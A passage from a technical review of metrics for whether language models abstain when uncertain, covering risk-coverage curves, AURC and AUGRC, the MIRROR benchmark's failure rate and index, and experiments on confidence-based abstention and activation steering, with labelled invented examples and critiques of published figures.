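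In the invented example, A is also zero, and D is 73% for the model and 90% for the cut-off. At 87% coverage, D is multiplied by only 0.15, so this 17-point difference becomes a 2.5-point difference in risk. The factor would be 1 at 50% coverage and 4 at 20%. The height above the curve therefore tends to be small for any model that rarely abstains, however badly it chooses questions, so researchers should be careful about comparing heights between models with different coverage.

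Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three ways of training models to abstain: TruthRL and UCPO, which use reinforcement learning, and R-Tuning, which teaches the model to label each answer as sure or unsure. They counted "unsure" as an abstention. The table shows risks averaged over three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

| Abstention training | Risk with the trained model's own abstentions | Starting model with a semantic-entropy cut-off | Accuracy-trained model with a probe cut-off |
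|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

*Each row uses the coverage of the abstention-trained models in that row, so risks are comparable only within a row.*

On average, the models trained with R-Tuning and UCPO lie above the starting model's curve, so a simple confidence cut-off would have done better than their own decisions. The models trained with TruthRL lie below the curve, which can happen because a model gives better answers or because its decisions use information that the confidence signal lacks. For TruthRL, the split of the risk suggested that better answers were the main reason. Zhang and colleagues did not report this split for R-Tuning or UCPO, so worse answers may explain part of those models' higher risk.

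The last column comes from a method that trains a model only to answer correctly and then applies a cut-off to a probe's estimate of correctness. It was compared with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for abstaining, and its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. The cut-off also gives control over coverage, whereas changing TruthRL's reward moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine combinations of model and test.

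The height of the curve depends heavily on the signal. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA at 72.7% coverage, risk is about 16 points higher with a simple token-probability signal than with semantic entropy.

### Self-verification and the baseline it has to beat

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) used risk–coverage curves to test whether asking a model to check its own answer gives a better signal. The model answered multiple-choice questions by scoring each option by the average log-probability of its tokens. The self-verification signal was the model's P(True) for the option it chose. The tests were ARC-Challenge, which requires difficult reasoning and background knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

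| Signal for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge, risk at 80% coverage | ARC-Challenge, risk at 50% | TruthfulQA, risk at 80% | TruthfulQA, risk at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| Summed log-probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |

Self-verification helped a lot on ARC-Challenge and much less on TruthfulQA, where it was harmful for TinyLlama-1.1B, the smallest model. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.36 on TruthfulQA means that it tended to assign higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, so withholding the least confident answers would generally increase the risk. Rewording the checking prompt raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

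The last row of the table uses the total log-probability of each option instead of the average. This method needs no second prompt, and its risk is lower than that of self-verification in three of the four columns. But summing can also change which option the model picks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the confidence signal. With averaging, the model got 39.8% of ARC-Challenge questions wrong. If it skipped 20% of the questions and every skipped answer was wrong, its risk on the rest would still be 24.8%. Self-verification came close to that limit, while summing went below it, which is possible only if summing gave more accurate answers before any questions were skipped.

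None of the models in this experiment chose when to abstain. The results describe how much an outside rule could gain by using each signal to make that choice. They therefore provide a risk–coverage curve, but not the risk and coverage that would result from the models' own choices, which are needed to measure the gap.

### Accuracy and ranking in the same number

AURC is a poor measure of self-knowledge because it depends on the accuracy of the answers as well as the quality of the ranking. In Phalod's results for the small model Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, self-verification ranks its answers better than summed log-probability ranks its own (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.69) but has a worse AURC (0.275 against 0.233, where lower is better).

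*Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) reports a more extreme case. It uses the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which plots accuracy instead of risk, so higher is better. For a language model with 350 million parameters, additional training raised the area for P(True) from 26 to 55 out of 100 on one set of questions. The AUROC stayed at 50 out of 100, which is chance, so the model made fewer mistakes without getting better at recognizing them.

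Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, show the same problem with two classifiers that make ten predictions each. They use the area under a precision–recall curve, where a larger area is better, and note that risk–coverage curves share the drawback. The first classifier gets six predictions right and has an area of 0.863, well above the 0.64 that random confidence would give it. The second gets nine right and has an area of 0.865, below the 0.91 that random confidence would give it.

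Their correction, called refinement, is 1 minus the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the wrong answer has higher confidence. Each classifier has seven of these reversed pairs, out of 24 pairs for the first and nine for the second, which gives refinements of 0.71 and 0.22. Without ties, refinement is the same as AUROC. With ties, it is higher because a tied pair doesn't count as an error. The invented model has a refinement of 0.89 but an AUROC of 0.82, and a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get a perfect refinement of 1. AUROC is therefore safer for stated confidence, where ties are common.

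An older correction subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have, leaving the "excess" AURC. This doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy either, as the last row of the next table shows.

| Invented model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the example | 50% | 0.82 | 0.265 | 0.112 | 0.170 |
| Same answers, random confidence | 50% | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.250 |
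| Same answers, perfect ranking | 50% | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0 | 0.125 |
| More accurate model, random confidence | 90% | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.050 |

*Lower is better for the last three measures.*

The 90%-accurate model cannot distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, yet it beats the model from the example on all three area measures. This ranking may be reasonable for choosing which system to deploy, since a more accurate system is more useful, but it is misleading as a comparison of how well the systems detect their own errors.

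### Confident errors and unused coverage

The last column of the table is a measure that Traub, Bungert and colleagues proposed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Their main objection to AURC is that it gives too much weight to a few confident errors. A wrong answer at the top of the list raises the risk at every coverage, especially at low coverage, where few other answers dilute it. With 1,000 answers, a mistake in first place adds about 0.0075 to the area, roughly eleven times as much as one in the middle.

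This can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Traub and colleagues found that one confidence method had a better AURC than another with higher accuracy and a better ranking. A few confident errors out of 446 caused much of the difference, and they occurred on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Grading errors on factual questions could have a similar effect by counting confident correct answers as confident errors. In a check of 300 model outputs, Zhang and colleagues found that their automatic grader had marked 25 correct answers as wrong.

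Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions, including the skipped ones. They call this generalized risk. In the invented example, it is 40.5% for the model and 38.3% for the cut-off at the same coverage. The area under its curve, AUGRC, has a simple relationship with accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)²

Under AUGRC, a mistake ranked first counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence methods on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. The second term of the formula is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. Subtracting it leaves a measure of ranking quality scaled by how often a random pair contains one right and one wrong answer.

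AUGRC still averages over every coverage, including those that nobody would use. A company might not want a system that answers only 5% of its customers' questions, and a hospital might refuse to use one that answers 95%. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area only over the relevant range. For a particular model's gap, that range is the single coverage the model chose, so measuring the gap requires only the height of the curve at that point, although the area is useful for comparing signals.

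### Small samples and cut-offs chosen after the fact

Risk is undefined at zero coverage because there are no answers to divide by. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines it only for positive coverage, while Phalod starts the curve from an added point with a risk of 1. On a large test, that added point hardly changes the area under the curve. The noise just above zero coverage is a bigger problem. With the average log-probability signal, Phalod could keep the risk at or below 10% on ARC-Challenge only up to a coverage of 0.9%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that would be nine answers, and a single mistake among them would put the risk at 11%.

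With self-verification, the same measure rose to 46.3%. Both figures are likely to be somewhat optimistic because they come from searching the graded test answers for the highest coverage that met the limit. On new questions, the same cut-off could easily give a risk above 10%. Matching a model's coverage is less vulnerable to this because the researcher sets the cut-off using only the confidence values, not the grades. The result could still be optimistic if the researchers chose the signal, or the prompt that produced it, because it did well on the test.

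Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to predict whether the original model's answers were correct, and used another 500 TriviaQA questions to convert its scores into probabilities. They compared this predictor with the original model's own P(True), converted in the same way, at two cut-offs fixed before the test. On new TriviaQA questions, the predictor gave higher average coverage than P(True) (30.9% against 20.2%) and lower risk (14.5% against 23.0%). Loosening the cut-off on P(True) would normally have raised both coverage and risk, so the predictor must have a better risk–coverage curve. The result did not carry over well to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. With the same conversion and cut-offs, the system scored better with the predictor than with P(True), but worse than a system that refused every question.

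Abdaljalil and colleagues also fixed thresholds in advance for deciding whether evidence supports or contradicts a scientific claim, and used the same ones for every dataset and model. The confidence scores come from a separate model that compares parts of the claim with the evidence. Low risk at moderate coverage in such a system shows that the checking works, but not that the language model could recognize its own errors.

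### Answers to the skipped questions

As with AUROC, answers to the questions the model declined usually have to come from a second run, which may change them. In the invented example, the height above the curve equals 22 wrong answers out of 870. If the second run made 22 more mistakes among the answers kept by the cut-off, the gap would disappear, even though the model's choice of questions would be just as poor.

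Zhang and colleagues also tried to draw a curve for Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training without forcing it to answer the questions it had skipped. They fitted a probe to the answers the model had chosen to give and withheld the least confident ones. The resulting curve stops at the model's own coverage because there were no more answers to add. It can show whether the model should have skipped more questions, but not whether it was right to skip the ones it did.

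Their main comparison avoids this limit by using the starting model's answers to grade the skipped questions. But the trained model might have correctly answered some questions that the starting model got wrong, and skipping those would still count as a good decision.

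## Wrong answers on questions flagged as uncertain

The most direct way to measure the gap is to choose a confidence cut-off, flag every question on which the model's confidence is below it, and count how many of the flagged questions the model answers incorrectly. This requires no curve and no assumptions about how the confidence values are distributed, but the result is easy to misread.

In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.5 flags the 400 questions at confidence 0.1 and 0.3. The model answers 300 of them and gets 238 wrong. Three percentages describe this result:

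- The model answers 75% of the flagged questions (300 of 400).
- It gives wrong answers to 59.5% of the flagged questions (238 of 400).
- Of its answers to flagged questions, 79.3% are wrong (238 of 300).

Only the 75% measures willingness to answer. The 79.3% mainly reflects how hard the flagged questions are for the model. If it had answered all 400, 80% of its answers would have been wrong, and if it had answered just ten, the expected share of wrong answers would still have been between 70% and 90%. The 59.5% is the product of the other two figures, so it mixes willingness with difficulty. The model answers 95% of the unflagged questions, compared with 75% of the flagged ones, so its confidence does affect its decisions, though not by much.

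In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a Llama model trained to state its confidence accurately gave a confidence of 0, meaning no chance of being right, on 32.6% of questions from the HotpotQA test but abstained on only 6.9%. It therefore answered at least 79% of the questions on which it gave a confidence of 0, even if all its abstentions were among them. But when the stated confidence was 0, an abstention earned the same reward as a wrong answer, so the training did not favor abstaining.

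The count also means little if the model has no way to abstain. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on financial documents and required an answer and a confidence score for every question. A low-confidence wrong answer in such a test may only show that the model followed instructions.

### The choice of cut-off

Moving the cut-off changes all three percentages, even though the model's behaviour stays the same.

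| Flag questions with confidence below | Flagged | Answered | Wrong | Share of flagged answered | Wrong, as share of flagged | Wrong, as share of flagged answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 140 | 126 | 70% | 63.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 300 | 238 | 75% | 59.5% | 79.3% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 480 | 328 | 80% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 670 | 385 | 84% | 48.1% | 57.5% |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

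With a higher cut-off, the model seems more willing to answer flagged questions but gets a smaller share of them wrong. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Kumaran and colleagues estimate a model's own threshold by fitting a curve to how often it abstains at each level of confidence, so they don't have to choose a cut-off in advance.

The cut-off for flagging answers as uncertain is harder to choose when it is based on stated confidence, because models often report the same few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's most common report on a scale of 0 to 100 was 95. Raising the cut-off from 95 to 96 would flag all of those answers at once.

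### Overconfident models flag fewer questions

Suppose the invented model reported a confidence 0.25 higher at every level, up to a maximum of 1, but otherwise behaved the same and gave the same 405 wrong answers. A cut-off of 0.5 would then flag only 200 questions, and the number of wrong answers on flagged questions would fall from 238 to 126. If the increase were 0.45 instead, the cut-off would flag no questions and the number would fall to zero.

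Real models differ by about this much. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about land change in four decades of satellite imagery and recorded a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

| Model | AUROC of confidence | Answers with confidence below 0.7 | Share of those that were wrong | Wrong and below 0.7, as share of all answers |
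|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 37.4% | 21.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 4.3% | 19.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.75 | 23.3% | 22.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 66.1% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash's confidence is the worst of the six models' at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though the model has the best result in the last column. About 13% of its answers were wrong and had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the most informative confidence but the second-highest share of flagged wrong answers. Most of the answers that the Claude models gave with confidence below 0.7 were right, so answering was a mistake only if a wrong answer did more harm than a right answer did good.

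One remedy is to flag the same share of each model's answers, such as the 30% with the lowest confidence. This removes the effect of general overconfidence but fails when a model gives most of its answers the same confidence score, because the ranking then has no clear bottom 30%.

The way researchers ask a model about its confidence can matter as much as the cut-off for flagging an answer as uncertain. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. Flagging by the numeric rating would miss most of the cases in which this model was willing to abstain. The model showed uncertainty more reliably by abstaining than by giving a number, which is the reverse of the gap that researchers usually look for.

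### Correct answers lost

A model that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer to a flagged one, so the count of these wrong answers needs to be paired with a measure that rises when a model abstains too much. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists a prudence score, which measures how often a model abstains when it should, and an over-conservativeness score, which measures how often it abstains when it doesn't need to. The invented model abstains on 19% of the questions it would get wrong and 7% of those it would get right. If it skipped every flagged question, it would avoid 238 wrong answers and lose 62 right ones.

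*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports enough data to do the same calculation for real models. GPT-5.5 answered every question in a set of short factual questions and got 41.0% wrong. With a gate that replaced some answers with "I don't know", it answered 85.0% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 29.7% of all questions. Right answers fell from 59.0% to about 55.3%, so the gate removed about three wrong answers for each right one. Skipping 15% of the questions at random would have removed more right answers than wrong ones.

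### The MIRROR benchmark

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, applies a count of this type to AI agents, which can hand a task to a tool or a person as well as answer it. The benchmark covers 16 models from eight developers, with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters where the size is known. It begins with 5,000 multiple-choice questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning, and elicits self-knowledge in five ways:

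- The model bets between 1 and 10 points on its answer.
- The model may skip the question for one guaranteed point, while a right answer earns three points and a wrong answer loses one. Skipping pays when the chance of being right is below 50%.
- The model chooses between an easy question and a harder one that is worth more.
- The model may use a calculator or search engine, ask an expert, or flag the question for review.
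- The model answers without special instructions, and Wang looks for hedging in the text.

The main experiment has 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. For each part, the model may proceed by itself, use a tool or defer. Wang calls a domain "weak" for a model if its accuracy there, when it answers without special instructions, is below its own median across the eight domains. The Confident Failure Rate (CFR) is then:

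CFR = weak-domain parts where the model proceeds and is wrong / all weak-domain parts

This corresponds to the 59.5% in the invented example. Using a tool or deferring never counts as a failure. Wang measured the rate in four conditions:

| Condition | Mean CFR |
|---|---|
| The model receives no information about its accuracy | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores from the benchmark | 0.605 |
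| The model sees its scores and instructions on how to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide whether the model may proceed | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no significant difference (p = 0.90). Adding instructions lowered the rate significantly, and the outside program lowered it much further, for a total reduction of 76%. Wang concludes that the models have partial knowledge of their weaknesses but fail to act on it, and that developers should impose external limits instead of trying to improve the models' self-knowledge.

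### Did the models know?

The CFR doesn't use a confidence signal, despite its name. The flag comes from accuracy that Wang measured, so a model with no information about its own weaknesses could still have a high CFR. Splitting at the median also gives every model weak domains, however good it is. A model that always proceeds has a CFR equal to its error rate in those domains.

Evidence that the models knew where they were weak has to come from elsewhere in the benchmark, and there is little of it. If the five methods measured the same self-knowledge, they should agree about which questions are hard for a model. For the eight models Wang reports, the average rank correlation between the methods ranges from −0.06 to 0.36, and it is 0.11 or lower for six of them.

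The "MIRROR gap" is the average absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers without special instructions. Wang also reads this gap as a sign of overconfidence because it is positive for every model, but an average of absolute differences can't be negative, and a change in accuracy between two prompts doesn't measure confidence. The size of the bets is better evidence, since it was often poorly calibrated.

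Wang compared several rules for choosing which parts to hand over, applying each to the models' answers from the uninformed condition. Each rule handed over 48.4% of all parts, so choosing at random would remove about 48.4% of the wrong answers in weak domains. A cut-off on confidence removed 49.8%, a substitute for self-consistency removed 48.9%, and confidence corrected for poor calibration removed 52.1%. These signals were barely better than chance at finding the errors that the CFR counts. A better signal might have found more of them, but the results do not show that the models recognized their errors and proceeded anyway.

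In the same comparison, handing over every part from a weak domain necessarily brought the CFR to zero, because the CFR counts only answers that this rule forbids. It excludes wrong answers in other domains, so a confidence cut-off that catches some of those does not lower the CFR by doing so.

The finding that models did not react to their scores is more informative. It suggests that models change their behavior when given instructions for using a list of average accuracies, but not when given the list alone. This could reflect a failure of control, or the models may have had no reason to think deferring was better until they were told so in the prompt.

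### The Knowing–Doing Index

Wang combines the two halves of the argument in the Knowing–Doing Index (KDI):

KDI = MIRROR gap − (1 − CFR)

The CFR here comes from the uninformed condition. Wang interprets a negative KDI as a sign that a model "knows better than it acts", and 13 of the 16 models have one. But the KDI rises as failures rise, so the formula gives the most negative score to a model that never fails and has a small gap. That score is close to −1, whereas a model that fails on every weak-domain part has a KDI equal to its gap, which is zero or higher. Wang's 20 human participants had a CFR of zero and would probably score near −1.

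Most of the published values also don't follow from the formula. DeepSeek-R1 has a gap of 0.139 and a CFR of 0.387, which gives −0.474, but the paper lists −0.028. For Llama 3.3 70B, the formula gives −0.186, but the paper lists +0.049. The index can't be used to measure the gap. Wang describes it as a secondary diagnostic and rests the main claim on the four conditions, so its errors don't affect the CFR results.

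### What blocking cost

Blocking answers lowers the CFR by definition, so it is useful to know how many right answers were also blocked. Wang reports the share of task parts that models handled alone and the share they handled correctly, averaged over 11 models. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share they got wrong.

| Condition | Handled alone | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 89.8% | 32.4% | 57.4% |
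| Own scores | 84.7% | 31.0% | 53.7% |
| Scores and instructions | 76.5% | 28.8% | 47.7% |
| Outside program decides | 45.7% | 21.0% | 24.7% |

*All figures are shares of all task parts, in weak and other domains.*

The outside program removed 32.7 percentage points of wrong answers and 11.4 points of right ones, about a third of all the right answers. Its choices were better than random, but not much better. Because the models made so many mistakes, blocking the same number of answers at random would have reduced wrong answers to about 29.2% and right answers to 16.5%. Most of the fall in errors therefore came from answering less. By Wang's count, the model would not have failed on 38.7% of the parts that the program handed over.

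Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on what happens to the blocked parts. If they receive no credit, blocking improves the total score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.35 of the credit for a right one. If a person or tool takes over, the gain depends on their accuracy. A perfect substitute would raise the share of parts completed correctly by 35 percentage points. The real substitutes Wang measured were right only 50.2% of the time, and with them the gain was about 10 points.

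### Figures that disagree

*MIRROR* is a single-author preprint that seems to combine results from different versions of the analysis. The headline reduction is 76%, but a table comparing the benchmark with earlier work gives 62%. The paper estimates that 562 of 1,000 tasks fail without the outside program and 214 fail with it, which matches the 62% figure rather than the 76% drop from 0.600 to 0.143. In the uninformed condition, the highest CFR is 0.937 according to the text, but the results table lists 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3. The main chart's heading refers to ten models, but its caption refers to 16.

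The 76% reduction is probably too high, even judging by the paper's own data. One of the three versions of the experiment offered no tools and had no condition with an outside program. Its CFR in the uninformed condition was 70%, so including it raises the starting average but not the final one. In the two versions that had all four conditions, the reduction was about 60%, and a check with three definitions of a weak domain gave between 53% and 61%. Failed requests to the models also left 28% of the task parts without a result, which adds to the uncertainty. When Wang counted missing results as wrong, the reduction was 55.5%.

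The CFR may also be unstable. On a smaller set of tasks run at a higher temperature, Mistral Large had a CFR of 0.260, compared with 0.907 in the main experiment. Wang suggests that random variation sometimes produces right answers, but this effect seems too weak to explain such a large drop.

### Retrying the flagged questions

An outside program can also respond to low confidence by asking the model to try again. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike Wang's program, this one uses the model's own ratings. The model rates its chance of success before it starts a problem and rates its answer afterwards. A small classifier, fitted on 100 other problems, uses both ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or request another attempt, up to four in total. The system never abstains, and if there are several attempts, a separate call to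 the model picks one.

On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. The gain came from problems where the model had rated its first answer low or medium. Accuracy on the low-rated problems rose from 16% to 42%, so the share of wrong answers on these flagged problems fell from 84% to 58%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 55% on problems with medium ratings and fell from 67% to 64% on those with high ratings.

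Low ratings marked problems where the first answer was usually wrong, but this doesn't show that the ratings caused the gain, because the system also gave the model more attempts. In a test on 100 problems, the selective system scored 47.0%, a version that made the same number of retries at random scored 45.7%, and a single attempt scored 44.0%. The test was too small to distinguish the three, since the confidence interval for the selective system runs from 37% to 57%. On the full set of problems, generating four attempts for every problem and choosing among them scored 53.7%, but cost nearly twice as much to run as the selective system.

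The title's claim that models do not act on what they know is based on how long they reason, not on whether they abstain. The researchers compared how long nine models reasoned about problems they had rated with low and high confidence, and found no consistent tendency to reason longer when confidence was low. Claude models often wrote less on problems they rated with high confidence, while several models with public weights wrote more. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that passed all the study's tests of whether its ratings were informative and well calibrated, and the only one on which the researchers tried the retry system.

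## Experiments that measure confidence first and offer abstention afterwards

The failure counts in *MIRROR* do not use a confidence signal, so they cannot show whether models act on the signals they have. To test this directly, Kumaran and colleagues measured each model's confidence when it had to answer every question, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain.

### Why the order matters

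If a question has four answers and a fifth option to abstain, the model's probabilities for the five options add up to 1, so if abstaining gets 0.6, no answer can get more than 0.4. Confidence measured in a run with all five options would be low whenever the model abstains, even if its reason for abstaining had nothing to do with doubt about the answer. Measuring confidence in an earlier run, with only the four answers, removes this built-in link.

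In one part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold, and they varied the threshold. Confidence measured in the same run correlated strongly with abstention (−0.91), while the threshold had a correlation of only 0.11, as if the instruction hardly mattered. When they used confidence from the earlier run instead, the correlations were −0.69 for confidence and 0.63 for the threshold.

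However, the model's preferred answer can change in the second run. With the abstention option present, GPT-4o's original choice was still the most probable of the four answers on 82% of questions. On the other 18%, the confidence measured in the first run was for an answer the model no longer preferred.

### Free abstention and the implicit threshold

The test used 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. Each had the right answer, a similar wrong answer, a less similar wrong answer and an unrelated one. For the question about the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate". The main results cover GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

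In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of four answers, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale the models' token-probability confidence so that it roughly matched accuracy.

Phase 2 added the option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues then modelled the chance of abstaining on a question as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

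where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The difficulty score is the share of 20 runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o chose the right answer, so a high score means an easy question. The model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which it abstains half the time:

implicit threshold = −(β₀ + β_D × difficulty) / β_C

GPT-4o's threshold was about 77% confidence. The size of β_C determines how sharply behaviour changes around the threshold, and for GPT-4o the change was gradual. On the fitted curve, it abstains on about 27% of questions even at 97% confidence, and answers about 27% at 57% confidence.

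The 77% threshold is uncertain. It comes from a version of the model that includes difficulty, while the published coefficients for confidence alone (β₀ = 2.746, β_C = −4.871) put the threshold at 56%. Difficulty added almost nothing to the predictions, so including it should not move the threshold that far. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Confidence was a much stronger predictor of abstention than the alternatives, with an effect about ten times as large as that of difficulty, of how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, or of any measured feature of the question's topic and wording. But those alternatives were weak predictors, and confidence alone left most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

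### Steering Gemma's activations

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal link with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to its activations as it processes a question. Steering requires access to the activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B.

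To build the vector, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. They chose 25 on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which it was only slightly more probable. The vector was the difference between Gemma's average activations on the two groups. They then added or subtracted it at various strengths on 500 other questions.

Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, on 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, falling from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%. This small change is roughly what one would expect, because steering added the same vector on every question, and that vector contains no information about which answers are wrong.

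The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Steering seemed to work mainly by changing Gemma's confidence, measured as how probable its answers were relative to abstaining. This accounted for about 67% of the effect, while changes in how often Gemma abstained when its best answer had a given probability accounted for 26%. The shares are approximate because the parts of the effect do not add up exactly in this kind of model.

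This result is weaker than it sounds because the measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option. Gemma picks the most probable option, so a rise in the probability of abstaining is nearly the same as the abstention it is supposed to explain. The steering vector has a similar problem, because abstaining had an average probability of 0.27 in the group with small leads and 0.12 in the other group. The vector may therefore partly push the model towards abstaining, whatever its confidence in its answer.

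The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but it is less convincing as evidence that this direction represents confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from Phase 2 because steering vectors are supposed to come from the setting where researchers apply them. A vector from Phase 1, which had no abstention option, would have been a cleaner test.

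### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4, the prompt instructed the models to silently estimate the probability that their answer was correct, and to give the answer only if that probability exceeded a stated threshold. Otherwise they were to choose a fifth option, which meant asking an all-knowing model for help. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose and less on questions where their Phase 1 confidence was high. The table shows what the fitted curves imply for a question with a Phase 1 confidence of 80%.

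| Model | Stated threshold at which it abstains half the time | Chance of abstaining at a threshold of 0% | Chance of abstaining at a threshold of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 18% | 85% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 9% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 13% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 4% | 94% |
| Exact compliance | 80% | 0% | 100% |

*The last two columns are calculations from the published parameters.*

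None of the models followed the instruction closely. DeepSeek's midpoint is almost right, but its behaviour changes the least between the two extremes. GPT-4o is too cautious at this confidence and would abstain more often than not even if the prompt asked for only 50% confidence. Still, the thresholds had a large effect, unlike the stated penalties for wrong answers in the RiskEval evaluation.

### How much GPT-4o gained by abstaining

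In Phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Skipping the same number of questions at random would have left accuracy at about 63.7%, so GPT-4o's choice of which questions to skip raised it by only 5.4 points.

Kumaran and colleagues do not report the accuracy that a simple confidence cut-off would have achieved at the same coverage of 43.4%, but it can be estimated from their AUROC. The estimate relies on the assumption from signal detection theory that confidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for right and wrong answers. With an AUROC of 0.75, the means of the two distributions are 0.95 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that keeps 43.4% of all answers then keeps about 56% of the right ones and 21%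 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 82%. With an AUROC of 0.90, the same calculation gives about 94%.

The paper's main text gives 0.90 where it describes rescaling confidence on the separate set of questions, while the supplement gives 0.746 for the 1,000 test questions. The lower value is the relevant one, so 82% is the better estimate. The difference is still puzzling, because two sets of 1,000 questions from the same benchmark would not normally differ by this much.

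At 82% accuracy, GPT-4o would have given about 356 right answers and 78 wrong ones, instead of 300 and 134. Assuming equal widths makes little difference, since the estimate would range from about 81% to 84% if the widths were as unequal as those Cacioli found in four small models. The paper cites a supplementary figure for the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, but that figure compares GPT-4o's performance in the two phases and doesn't plot a curve, so it can't confirm the estimate.

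Some of the shortfall could come from changed answers rather than poor choices about when to abstain. But to explain all of it, changes from right to wrong would have to outnumber changes from wrong to right by about 56 among the 434 answers.

The same calculation is possible for the other models:

| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Share answered in Phase 2 | Accuracy on those | AUROC of confidence | Estimated accuracy with a cut-off |
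|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 0.746 | 82% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 0.703 | 78% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 0.681 | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 0.631 | 60% |

*The last column is an estimate that assumes normal distributions of equal width.*

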